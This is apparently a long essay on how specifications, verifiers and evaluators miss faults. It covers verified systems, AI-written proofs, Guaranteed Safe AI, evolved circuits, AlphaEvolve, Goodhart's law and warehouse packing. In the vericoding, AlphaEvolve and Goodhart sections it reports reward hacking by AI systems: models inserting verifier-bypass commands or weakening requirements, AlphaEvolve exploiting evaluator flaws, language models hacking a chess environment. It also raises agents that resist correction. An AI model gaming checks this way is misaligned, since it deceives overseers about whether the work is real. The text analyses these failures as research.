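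The author can repair the specification one requirement at a time. In this table, the input is 3, 1, 3, and each row adds a requirement to those above it.

| Requirement on the output | Wrong output that still qualifies |
|---|---|
| It is in ascending order | An empty list |
| It is as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| It contains only numbers from the input | 1, 1, 1 |
| It contains every number from the input | 1, 1, 3 |
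| It contains each number as often as the input does | None |

The full specification requires the output to be 1, 3, 3 but leaves the solver free to choose the program. One valid program tries every order of the list until it finds one that ascends. Twenty numbers have 2.4 billion billion orders, so a computer that tried a billion a second could take 77 years. The proof would still be valid, because the specification sets no time limit.

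### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Few programs have a purpose as easy to state as sorting. A distributed system runs on several computers that hold copies of the same data and have to agree on it even when machines crash and messages get lost. The rules they follow to agree, called a protocol, are notoriously hard to program correctly. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) searched for bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. All three were research prototypes of 20,000 to 54,000 lines each.

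The researchers read the code and specifications, listed assumptions the developers might have made, and wrote tests for them. They also built a tool that produced realistic network and disk faults, such as repeated messages and incomplete disk writes. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They also checked for bugs known from unverified systems. They found 16 bugs in all.

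| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification let a server carry out one request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Interface to unverified code | 11 | Verdi erased its old copy of the data before it had safely written the new one |

Networks sometimes deliver the same message twice, and a bank's server that didn't recognise the repeat could credit one deposit twice. IronFleet's server did recognise repeats, but its specification didn't require this. When Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch the check off, the program still passed verification. The proof was valid, but it didn't include the usual guarantee that each request is carried out exactly once. The developers answered that they had known about the omission and didn't consider it a bug, because their definition of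 correctness didn't include that guarantee. They added a comment to the code to make this clear.

The other specification bug was in a Chapar test program in which one user uploads a photo and then a post announcing it. The program was supposed to confirm that anyone who could see the post could also see the photo. It checked the post a second time instead, so the test could never fail.

IronFleet's verifier first printed the number of errors it had found and then, if the prover had died, a message reporting that. The tool that reported whether verification had succeeded read only the first message. The IronFleet download also happened to contain a prover that couldn't start, because it came with incompatible libraries. Together, the two mistakes could make the tool report success for any program, including one that asserted a falsehood.

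Most of the interface bugs came from false assumptions about networks and disks. Chapar's algorithms assumed a reliable network, but its servers used a protocol that can lose or repeat messages, so a single lost message could permanently hide an update from some users. In another case, even verified code crashed. A function in Verdi ran out of working memory when one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind the others, and the proof didn't account for memory limits.

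Fonseca and colleagues also spent more than eight months looking for protocol bugs in the verified systems and found none. They then sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems in everyday use. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems were much larger and had far more users. The absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is still impressive, because programmers find protocols hardest and the proofs covered them.

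One proposed explanation for the reliability of verified code is redundancy. In ordinary software, one programming mistake is enough to cause a failure. In verified code, a failure requires both a programming mistake and a matching mistake in the specification or verifier that lets the proof miss it. The unverified interface code lacks this protection. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components of the systems studied, had no interface bugs.

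The interface is usually only a few hundred lines long, so people can test it thoroughly. The researchers' own test kit detected 13 of the 16 bugs. To test a specification, they deliberately damaged the program and checked whether verification still succeeded. When they randomly damaged three of IronFleet's functions, they needed an average of between 18 and 8,015 attempts, depending on the function, to disable the check for repeats without making verification fail. The method draws attention to behaviour missing from the specification, but someone still has to decide whether it matters.

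### A compiler under random tests

An earlier study had found much the same pattern in a compiler, a program that translates code into processor instructions. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the numbers the compiled versions printed. If the numbers differed, at least one compiler was wrong. The researchers reported more than 325 bugs in three years. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

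One of them was CompCert, whose developers had proved that most of its translation steps preserve a program's meaning. Its first silent error was in comparing −1 with a result that can be only 0 or 1. The correct answer is that −1 is smaller, but CompCert compared them as unsigned numbers, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295, and gave the opposite answer. This bug and five similar ones were in the front end, the part that reads the programmer's text, which the proof did not cover.

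Another problem was that CompCert's formal description of the processor left out a limit on the numbers an instruction can hold. To reserve 44,432 bytes of memory, the compiler produced an instruction containing −44,432, but that instruction has room only for numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. The assembler, a later program in the chain, rejected the instruction, so nobody received a faulty program. An assembler that dropped the extra bits would have changed the number to 21,104.

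Many of the bugs in the other compilers were in the optimiser, which rewrites programs to make them faster. The optimiser accounted for 49 of the 79 bugs reported in GCC and 75 of the 202 in LLVM, two widely used compilers. Yang and colleagues found no optimiser bugs in CompCert, where the proof covered the optimiser. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time testing CompCert, its development version was the only compiler in which they could find no mistranslations.

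CompCert's main developer responded to the bug reports by extending the proof to some of the code that had contained the bugs. Developers can therefore verify more of a system, but the proof then depends on a larger formal description of the language and the machine, which can be wrong.

### Programs and proofs written by AI

Verification used to be rare because proving a program correct takes much more labour than writing it. AI systems now do some of that work. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models thousands of formal specifications and asked for a program and a proof for each. They call this "vericoding", as opposed to "vibe coding", where a model writes a program from an informal description without a proof.

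The tasks used Dafny, Verus and Lean. The first two find much of the proof automatically when the author adds hints, while in Lean the author has to guide the proof in more detail. *AlgoVeri* (2026) later tested newer models on classical algorithms, including harder ones that work on graphs.

| Percentage of tasks solved | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues, best single model | 67.5 | 30.9 | 17.9 |
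| Bursuc and colleagues, at least one of nine models | 82 | 44 | 27 |
| *AlgoVeri*, Gemini-3 Flash | 40.3 | 24.7 | 7.8 |
| *AlgoVeri*, GPT-5.3 Codex | 42.9 | 11.7 | 11.7 |

Dafny probably leads Verus partly because its proofs can ignore overflow. Dafny's integers can be as large as necessary, whereas a Verus proof has to show that a processor's fixed-size integers won't overflow. Bursuc and colleagues also suspect that the Lean code in the models' training data was mainly mathematics.

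The models are improving quickly. On DafnyBench, an older test, the best score rose from 68 per cent in June 2024 to 89 per cent in 2025, and at least one model solved 96 per cent of the tasks. But as *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) points out, models only have to supply missing annotations, the hints that help the verifier. They don't have to write the program or decide what it should do. *WybeCoder* (2026) reports that combining methods of verification raised scores on a Lean test from 15 to 55 per cent. Newer models would probably exceed all these scores.

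Bursuc and colleagues also read a random sample of successful answers, five for each combination of language and problem source. About 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak, and another 15 per cent were poor translations from another language. The models answered some weak specifications with trivial programs, much like the sorting program that returns an empty list. About a quarter of the proofs in this small sample were therefore valid, but for a different problem from the intended one.

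The researchers also had to stop models from weakening the task. A model could insert a command that makes the verifier accept a claim without proof, or replace the requirement with one that is always true. *AlgoVeri* screened for answers that the verifier accepted but that ignored the instructions, which lowered Gemini-3 Flash's score in Dafny by about 15 per cent. *WybeCoder* deals with the related problem of specifications that already contain the algorithm. If the specification of sorting includes a sorting program, a model can copy that program, along with any mistakes in it, and prove that the copy agrees with the original.

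Many users would rather describe a program in plain language and let the model write the specification too. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) reports that five of the seven models tested produced no verified Dafny program this way. The best model succeeded on about 55 per cent of the tasks when it had five attempts at each. As with OpenAI's Lean proofs, passing the verifier doesn't show that the specification is right, and a model that writes its own specification can raise its score by writing one that requires less of the program.

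The slow sorting program also has real counterparts. The AI system in *AxDafny* (2026) wrote verified programs for 52 of 100 medium-difficulty programming problems. When the researchers ran those 52 on the original tests, 44 took too long, 2 used too much memory and only 6 passed. None of the failures contradicts the proofs, which did not cover the time and memory limits.

A more practical example is lean-zip, a program for compressing files. Kim Morrison, one of Lean's developers, produced it in about two months in 2026 with Anthropic's coding system Claude Code. According to the slides *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026), the work took about 660 sessions. The main theorem is that compressing any data under one gibibyte and then decompressing it returns exactly the original data. Testing could not establish this for every file. But the theorem would also hold for a program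 that left every file unchanged, so users need other theorems or ordinary tests to know that the files get smaller.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes testing the compression program lean-zip with 105 million unusual inputs. The tests found no memory faults, a common cause of security holes in compression software, in the program's own code. They did find two bugs, both outside the proofs. One was in lean-zip's unverified code and let an attacker make the program stop responding. The other was a buffer overflow (writing data beyond the memory set aside for it) in the Lean runtime, which every compiled Lean program relies on.

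In 2017, Fonseca and colleagues found serious tool bugs only in the software around the verifiers, not in the parts that reason about proofs. Later bugs did affect proof checking. In July 2026, someone published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. Both Lean's kernel, the core that checks proofs, and an independent checker called Nanoda accepted it (Openwall, 2026). Three days later, a programmer traced the proof to a bug in the kernel. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a bug that let Lean accept a tiny false proof of the theorem. Lean's developers have fixed the bug in a newer version.

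People found these bugs quickly, partly because a short disproof of a famous conjecture attracts attention that a false proof about obscure software would not. Fonseca and colleagues had noted that a verifier's correctness matters more if the programmer is an adversary. The same is true if the programmer is an AI system that searches for anything the checker will accept, even if the system has no knowledge of the world.

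### Proofs about a water tank

Some researchers want to extend such proofs from programs to what AI systems do in the physical world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes that an AI system come with a quantitative safety guarantee based on a world model, a safety specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier. The verifier produces a proof, or some comparable assurance, that the system meets the specification as long as the world model is right. Drexler wanted to keep knowledge of the world away from the solver, whereas this proposal requires people to put it into an explicit model that others can examine.

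Suppose an AI system writes a controller for a tank that holds 1,000 litres. The safety specification is that the tank must never overflow. The world model contains three facts:

- water flows in at no more than 20 litres a second
- the valve closes within 5 seconds
- the gauge is wrong by at most 10 litres

The controller reads the gauge once a second and closes the valve when the reading reaches T litres. In the worst case, the gauge reads 10 litres too low, 20 more litres arrive before the next reading, and 100 more arrive while the valve closes. The tank can then contain up to T + 130 litres, so the controller is safe if T is 870 or less.

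The proof does not require knowing the exact flow. If the real flow is 15 litres a second, the proof still applies, and the tank stops filling earlier than necessary. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls for such conservative overapproximation where feasible. It says that the model need not describe the whole world but must cover every future effect relevant to the safety specification.

An assumption can also be too cautious. If we could safely assume only that the flow never exceeds 200 litres a second, up to 1,210 litres could arrive undetected or while the valve was closing. No value of T would then work, and the only controller that could be proved correct would be one that never opened the valve.

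### Can anyone prove a fact about the world?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that formal verification derives guarantees from complete sets of rules, which are rarely available for the real world. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete symbolic rules. Even if they did, he argues, people could hardly collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions to derive strong guarantees. In the tank example, no proof can establish that the valve closes within 5 seconds. Someone has to measure the closing time, and the valve may still stick later.

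Dickson also wrote that most advocates of the approach expected proofs of a zero failure rate. Agustin Martinez Suñe replied that the 2024 paper does not require this, because a safety specification can contain probabilities of harm. For example, the world model could include a chance of at most one in 100,000 that the valve sticks each time it should close. If it has to close ten times a day, the chance that it sticks at least once in a year is at most 3.65 per cent. The verifier can confirm that calculation, and the tank's owner can decide whether the risk is acceptable.

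This answers the complaint about zero failure rates, but people still have to justify the figure of one in 100,000. They can do so for a valve by testing it. If it closes successfully 300,000 times in a row, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is no higher than that, and at one closing every ten seconds the test takes five weeks. The result applies to valves and conditions like those in the test. Nobody can run 300,000 trials of how a society reacts to a new technology, so Dickson's objection is strongest there, where the proposal would matter most, and weakest where a test is easy to repeat.

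Zac Hatfield-Dodds concentrated on biology in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He estimated that some proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since researchers can't yet identify about 40 per cent of the RNA in the human body. He broadly favoured using AI to write verified software, but he didn't think it could replace work on AI safety, partly because developers who used AI only for this purpose would lose out to those who built generally capable AI.

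In 2025 Nora Ammann and her co-authors answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. They defended only this use of formal methods, not formal methods for AI safety in general. The approach is meant for AI systems that could model and exploit human psychology, and so may no longer be safe to talk to. If people receive only answers that a verifier has approved, the AI has fewer ways to influence them.

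A commenter on the reply thought the approach could not handle this kind of danger, and asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. "People may do anything" is sound, but as with a flow of 200 litres a second, almost no plan would be provably safe under it. The commenter accepted that people could remove such an AI's free choice by restricting it to tasks where they can prove that its answer is correct and the only one possible, but asked how much economically valuable work that would leave.

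Another comment called it "risible" to claim that people could verify non-trivial safety properties this way, and argued that a real guarantee would make it unnecessary to monitor an AI while it runs. The second point seems mistaken, because the guarantee depends on assumptions that can stop being true. A flow meter that sounds an alarm above 20 litres a second would alert the tank's owner that the proof no longer applies.

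A third possibility is to let AI systems learn the world model from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that improve a predictive model through experience while building a simpler symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. The agents would measure the difference between the two models and correct their behaviour when it departed from the specification. This would save people from writing the model by hand, but the verifier's conclusions would depend on the quality of the training data.

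A learned model can also be accurate on average and still unsafe. For example, a tank model could be right on every ordinary day and wrong only about floods. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone is not enough to establish that a world model is safe. Errors can enter at any stage, from the sensors to the updates that follow an action, and an error in one stage can lead to unsafe decisions in another.

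### ARIA's change of plan

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded the most direct attempt to build something like this. Its Safeguarded AI programme began under David Dalrymple and published its original plan in early 2024. According to Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the aim was to show that the most advanced AI could be economically useful in fields where failures are costly or dangerous. One part would develop mathematical tools, another would develop the machine learning, and a third would apply the results. Some teams worked with industrial partners on cutting costs and delivering more drugs on time. ARIA also invited proposals from economists, lawyers and political scientists on how to govern such systems.

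In June 2025, ARIA was seeking one team to lead the second phase of the machine-learning work, with a budget of £18 million, according to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025). It stopped the competition shortly before applications closed. In an interview that ARIA (2025) published that November, Dalrymple said he would probably have rejected every applicant anyway. The last four or five leading AI models had improved so fast that he expected many of the necessary abilities to emerge without ARIA's help. When he mentioned this to colleagues, ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once.

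ARIA moved its effort to the mathematical tools. Dalrymple later became a technical adviser, and Ammann, who had been the programme's technical specialist, became its director. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes the new focus as a broader set of tools for mathematical assurance, with cybersecurity as the main application. ARIA had also named microelectronics as a likely early application. By August 2026 the page listed the machine-learning part as cancelled, though ARIA maintains that the core mission is the same.

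The decision is consistent with the vericoding results, in which models got better at finding proofs much faster than anyone got better at specifying what to prove. ARIA now expects other organisations to supply the solver, and is paying for the tools people need to work with it.

ARIA attributes the change to progress in AI, not to its critics, but cybersecurity is also the field where the critics have the least to object to. Hatfield-Dodds welcomed verified software, and a commenter who considered most of the Guaranteed Safe AI plan unworkable thought its proposals for software security were worth keeping. Programs and chips follow rules that people wrote down, so a world model of a computer network can be far more complete than one of a human body. But the network also includes employees who can give away a password, and processors that can leak data in ways their manuals don't mention.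 Attackers look for false assumptions in the model, so the people who write it will have to look for them first.

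## Evolved circuits and AlphaEvolve as searches guided by tests

People can often test a valve or a chip even when they cannot write down a reliable model of it. Search by variation and selection relies on such tests. It starts with a set of candidates, which may be random, tests each one, and keeps those with the best scores. It then makes altered copies of these, tests the copies, and repeats, often for thousands of rounds.

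The evaluator replaces most of the written specification. If it is a physical test, the score depends on everything that affects the result, so facts about the world can influence the search even if nobody has stated or thought of them.

### Telling two tones apart

Adrian Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used such a search to design a circuit on a chip made of small cells whose functions and connections a computer can change. The circuit had to output 5 volts for a tone of 1 kilohertz and 0 volts for one of 10 kilohertz, or the reverse. A conventional designer would include a clock or a few timing components, but Thompson allowed neither and gave the search only 100 cells. Many people thought the task couldn't be done under these limits. Each cell reacts within a few billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth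 of a second.

A string of 1,800 bits configured the 100 cells, which allows about 10⁵⁴² different circuits. The search began with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one into the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the output. Apart from a scaling factor, the score was

| average output at 1 kHz − average output at 10 kHz |

The computer copied the best string unchanged into the next generation. It made the other 49 by combining and randomly altering strings, choosing higher-scoring strings more often.

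Thompson's measuring equipment read the two tones differently by about 0.7 per cent, so a useless circuit that only copied its input to its output earned a small positive score. The search got stuck on such circuits until he adjusted the readings so that these circuits scored zero.

The vertical bars in the formula mean that only the size of the difference counts, so a circuit could score well whichever tone produced 5 volts. The best circuit of generation 1,100 gave 5 volts for the slower tone, and by generation 2,800 the best one did the opposite. The last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. The 5,000 generations took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on something else.

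To find out how the final circuit worked, Thompson held the outputs of individual cells constant and watched for any effect. The circuit needed only 32 cells. Some of them had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he held them constant. He suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling. Designers normally prevent such interactions so that they can work out what a circuit will do.

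The circuit also depended on its surroundings. The chip's temperature had stayed between about 26 and 36°C during the search, and the circuit worked throughout that range. When Thompson warmed it to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output became unsteady. He also loaded the design into a different part of the same chip, and its score fell by about 7 per cent. Another 100 generations of evolution there restored perfect performance. He expected problems on other chips of the same model too, but did not test any in this experiment.

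In effect, the test conditions had become part of the specification. Nobody had written "between 26 and 36 degrees" or "in this corner of this chip", but a circuit lost no points for depending on anything that stayed the same for three weeks. Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. This repair is more general than Dantzig's limits on individual foods, because a circuit would score badly if it relied on any property that varied among the ten chips, even one that nobody had identified. The test would still not detect a dependence on something that all ten had in common.

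### The oscillator that was a radio

In 2002 Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, described a search that exploited something outside the circuit altogether. Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady alternating signal, with a frequency of 25 kilohertz. Oscillators normally use a capacitor for timing, but he supplied only ten transistors and a grid of programmable switches to connect them. For any output above 60 hertz, the score was

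a + k × (lowest frequency / highest frequency) × (25,000 − |25,000 − f|)

where a is the strength of the output, f its average frequency and k a constant. The ratio rewards a steady frequency, measured 20 times over 2 milliseconds. Below 60 hertz only a counted, so that the hum of the British mains supply, at 50 hertz, could not pass for oscillation.

As a compromise, Layzell made the first term reward any strong output, even noise. Transistors connected at random hardly ever oscillate, so preliminary searches that rewarded only oscillation had no promising circuits to improve.

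Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed only a weak signal whose frequency changed rapidly. They were amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, with the circuit board's copper tracks serving as the aerial. These signals happened to be steady enough for 2 milliseconds at a time. Layzell had guarded against interference from the mains but not from the computers.

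Even the real oscillators were fragile. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 per cent. Some circuits stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, circuits had worked only while the oscilloscope was connected, because current was flowing through it.

Neither search had a world model, but Layzell's could still use radio waves because each score depended partly on conditions in the room. A designer who wants to keep facts about the world from a solver therefore has to control the tests as well as the problem text.

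Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because the programmer must decide in advance what the simulated circuit can respond to. By this argument, the simulation server in Drexler's design system reveals less about the world than a workbench would. It is also less accurate. A simulation of the real oscillators did not oscillate, even when it included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected.

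Exploiting a radio signal also falls far short of making a plan. These searches could find something to exploit only if a series of small improvements led to it. In Thompson's earlier experiments, the test registered only whether the output was above or below a threshold, and the search made no progress. A plan whose steps help only when all of them are in place would be very hard to find this way.

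### How AlphaEvolve works

Random changes seldom improve a long computer program. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, uses language models to suggest changes instead. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a cycle that starts with a person and then runs automatically:

1. A person writes an evaluator, supplies a working program, however crude, and marks the parts that may change. The person can add advice or research papers.
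2. The system takes a program from its database and puts it into a prompt, along with some other programs and their scores.
3. A language model proposes changes to particular lines. The original version used two models, a fast one for quantity and a stronger one for occasional better ideas.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program. It can begin with easy tests and move on to expensive ones only if the results are promising.
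5. The program and its scores go into the database, which keeps a variety of programs so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early.

In VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, Novikov says his team focuses on problems where a computer can check each proposal and measure its quality. That excludes problems that require a person to run experiments by hand.

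AlphaEvolve is only a partial example of a solver without a world model, because its language models learned from a vast amount of text. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), a study of 67 problems co-written by the mathematician Terence Tao, shows the effect of this training. One problem asked for the smallest set of points with a certain property. AlphaEvolve did much worse than the best known solution until the researchers told it what size was possible. It then found sets of that size. Thompson's search could not have used such a hint. On another problem, AlphaEvolve's answer closely matched a published construction that the researchers had not given it. They considered this a fine example of discovery, though the language model may have seen the construction in training.

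### Results at Google and elsewhere

AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables of numbers) with 48 multiplications instead of 49. It was the first improvement in 56 years for matrices of complex numbers. Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems, and it matched the best known answer in about 75 per cent of them and improved on it in about 20 per cent.

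AIwire (2025) reports DeepMind's claim that Google had used AlphaEvolve's new method of assigning jobs to machines for over a year, and that it recovered about 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also simplified a circuit in the design of Google's AI chips without changing what the circuit does, and sped up the training of a language model that AlphaEvolve uses.

Engineers can prove before manufacture that the simpler circuit gives the same outputs as the old one, but they cannot prove in advance how well the scheduling method will work, because that depends on which jobs arrive. A year of operation is better evidence for the scheduling method than any advance test, although the figure comes from the company that made the system. Both solutions are code that an engineer can read before using it, which is an advantage over Thompson's circuit.

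More recent work shows how much people still contribute. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), AlphaEvolve improves software that calculates with encrypted data on Google's chips, but a programmer still supplies expert instructions, example code and the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months discovering hidden constraints and finding scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues needed only a few hours on average to set up a problem, but they also got better with practice, and specialists in a problem always did much better than other users.

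### Functions that fooled the test

Georgiev and colleagues also describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited faults in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. It happened with the first problem they tried, which was to find a function that overlaps as much as possible with a shifted copy of itself, whatever the shift between 0 and 1. Mathematicians had proved that the best possible score lies between 0.37 and 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the overlap by numerical integration, which calculates the function's value at a limited number of points. Every time, AlphaEvolve eventually found a highly irregular function with an impossibly high score.

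As a simpler example, suppose an evaluator estimates the area under a function between 0 and 1 from its values at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function cos(20πx) equals 1 at all eleven points, so the evaluator reports an area of 1. The true area is 0, because the function drops to −1 and returns to 1 between each pair of points. A rule that the function must never be negative would not help if the evaluator checked it at the same points. Adding a point halfway between each neighboring pair would reveal the error for this function, but cos(40πx) equals 1 at all the old and new points.

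As a better repair, the researchers suggest restricting the candidates to bounded step functions with steps of fixed width. Such a function is constant within each step, so a computer can calculate the areas exactly. They did not try this restriction on the first problem, but it had worked on several similar ones, where AlphaEvolve improved on the best known results.

Other evaluators had safeguards from the start. In the matrix problem, the evaluator rounded the numbers in each proposed method to whole or half numbers before checking it, so that it would not accept a method that was only approximately correct. In a problem about fitting triangles into the smallest area, the researchers calculated the area with a geometry program and confirmed it by sampling points. For one construction, a second AI system wrote a proof and a third translated it into Lean. In harder cases, where that translation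 was impossible, people checked the proofs.

Some of the loopholes involved evaluators that relied on judgements from cheap language models. Novikov and colleagues allow for such judgements when a quality is hard to define, such as the simplicity of a program. A search guided by a model's judgements can find whatever the model wrongly rates highly. Dai's search for phrases that people regard as insights has the same problem on a larger scale.

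In the overlap problem, the theorem ruled out any score above 0.411, so the fault was obvious. Engineers rarely have a proven limit on how good an answer can be, so they may mistake a false improvement of 3 per cent for a real one.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote about a similar problem in monetary policy. Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In a search, the measure is the evaluator's score, and the problem tends to get worse as the search gets stronger.

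Suppose engineers use a simulator to look for a better scheduling program. Ordinary candidates save between 0 and 10 per cent of computing time, with every value equally likely, and the simulator measures them correctly. One candidate in 10,000 triggers a bug in the simulator, so it appears to save 50 per cent but actually wastes 5 per cent. The engineers test n candidates and choose the one with the highest score.

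The chance that at least one of them triggers the bug is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. If none does, the winner saves 10n/(n + 1) per cent on average. Together these give the following averages:

| Candidates tested | Winner's score (%) | Real saving (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 10.3 | 9.8 |
| 1,000 | 13.8 | 8.6 |
| 10,000 | 35.3 | 0.5 |
| 100,000 | 50.0 | −5.0 |

As the search gets longer, the score and the real saving both rise at first, but the real saving peaks at about 80 candidates and then falls while the score keeps rising. None of the candidates has a goal, and the bug is equally rare among the first ten and the last ten. It matters more in a longer search because the search is more likely to include a program that triggers it, and any such program outscores those that don't.

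A bug that appeared to save only 12 per cent would win just as often and, like the haddock diet, look more plausible.

### Should people limit the search?

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) use this kind of effect to argue for a limit on how strongly developers optimise general-purpose AI. Let G be what the developers want, M the score they use in training, and ξ = M − G. Recent mathematical work on Goodhart's law suggests that the outcome of optimising M depends on whether extreme values are more common in G or in ξ.

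If extreme values are more common in G than in ξ, a very high score usually reflects real quality, and further optimisation continues to help. As extreme values of ξ become more common, further optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful. The scheduling example resembles the harmful case because the bug is worth 55 points and the best real saving is worth only 10.

Maier and colleagues add that nobody can write down everything people want from a general-purpose system, so developers cannot measure ξ or tell in advance where the harm will begin. They consider the harmful case a plausible default and expect highly optimised agents to resist correction, because an agent scores lower if people switch it off or restrict it. They conclude that developers should stop training early or limit the model's capacity.

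Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical results cover only particular families of probability distributions. Not knowing which case applies is a reason for caution, but it is not evidence for the worst case. Their better reason is that a score leaves many things out, and any of these omissions can let ξ grow. This is plausible for a system meant to satisfy people in general, but much less so for a search with an exact test. The matrix evaluator accepts only correct methods, so a longer search cannot produce a wrong one, and limiting the search would only have kept Google from making the discovery.

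Not knowing ξ also makes it hard to choose the limit. In the scheduling example, the best limit is about 80 candidates if one program in 10,000 triggers the bug, but about 800 if one in a million does. Engineers who don't know how common the bug is can't tell whether a limit of 300 is too low or too high. They could learn more by trying the winning program on a few real machines. Developers of general-purpose AI have no comparably easy way to find out whether a system does what they want in every situation it will meet, so the case for a limit is stronger there.

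The actions a system can take besides answering also matter. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment in which advanced language models had to beat a strong chess program. Once the models judged that they could not win by legal play, they often exploited flaws in the computer environment to register a win. An ordinary chess program can choose only legal moves, so it could not have done this however strongly people optimised it.

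## Warehouse packers and Boston families who rejected computed answers

When an evaluator misses a fault, the person who carries out the answer may still notice it. Dantzig was well placed to notice faults because he ate what his own program recommended, but in most organisations one group writes the specification and another carries out the answers. At the warehouses of Alibaba, a Chinese online retailer, a program specified which items workers should pack in which box and in what order. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages.

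### Four books in a box

Computer scientists call this kind of task bin packing. The candidates are ways of placing the items in the available boxes, and the constraints are that nothing may overlap or stick out. The objective of Alibaba's program was to fill as much of a box as possible, which favours the smallest box that will hold the order.

Suppose a customer orders four books, each 18 by 12 centimetres, which must lie flat in a single layer. The warehouse has one box with a floor of 30 by 30 centimetres and another of 40 by 30. The books cover 864 of the smaller box's 900 square centimetres, so the program chooses that box. But they fit only as a pinwheel, with each book at right angles to its neighbours and a 6-centimetre square hole in the middle. A packer who starts by laying two books parallel, with their long edges together, can add a third but not a fourth. In the larger box,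 the books fit in two rows of two, the arrangement most people would try first.

The program's answer is correct, but the instruction gives only the box and the order of the items. It omits the pinwheel, and the objective doesn't include the minute the packer spends looking for it. If she gives up and fetches the larger box, Sun and colleagues would call this a complexity deviation, which happens when workers are unwilling or unable to carry out an answer exactly.

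They distinguish it from an information deviation, in which the worker has a better solution because they know something missing from the program's data. For example, the data might describe a winter coat as a solid block, while the packer can see that it will squash into a smaller box. The specification lacks a fact in both cases, about the coat in this one and about the packer in the other.

Imdahl (2023), in *Human-AI Interaction in Supply Chain Decision-Making*, reports that roughly three quarters of the switches at Alibaba were to larger boxes. A worker might take a larger box because she can't find the arrangement that fits the smaller one, or because she has noticed that a glass lamp needs padding, and an observer can't easily tell which. Imdahl also reports that packing took 50 per cent longer when workers switched. Some of that extra time probably came from the orders, since awkward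 ones take longer to pack in any box.

### Predicting what packers will refuse

Sun and colleagues changed the program instead of retraining the workers. The new version predicts which packages workers are likely to move to a larger box and prescribes a larger box for them from the start. Given enough examples of workers abandoning pinwheels, it would assign the four books to the 40-by-30 box.

They tested this by randomly assigning orders to the old program or the new one. The trial covered 757 workers and 782,360 packages over two weeks in August and September 2018, according to Van Mieghem, one of the study's authors. Among the packages that the new program singled out, workers moved 23.8 per cent to a larger box, down from 29.5 per cent, and average packing time fell by 4.5 per cent.

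The 29.5 per cent also shows that the predictions were rough. Under the old program, workers did not switch to a larger box for about seven in ten of these packages, so the new program gave many orders more cardboard than they needed. The time saved seems to have been worth more than the extra cardboard. In *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, Miller (2020) reported an estimate, made before the study was published, that the change could save Alibaba over $2.6 million a year.

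The change has a drawback for information deviations. If workers keep choosing larger boxes for lamps, the new program will leave room for padding, but nobody will have recorded that lamps break. If the supplier then starts shipping lamps in padded cartons, the program will keep leaving the unneeded space until enough workers switch back to smaller boxes.

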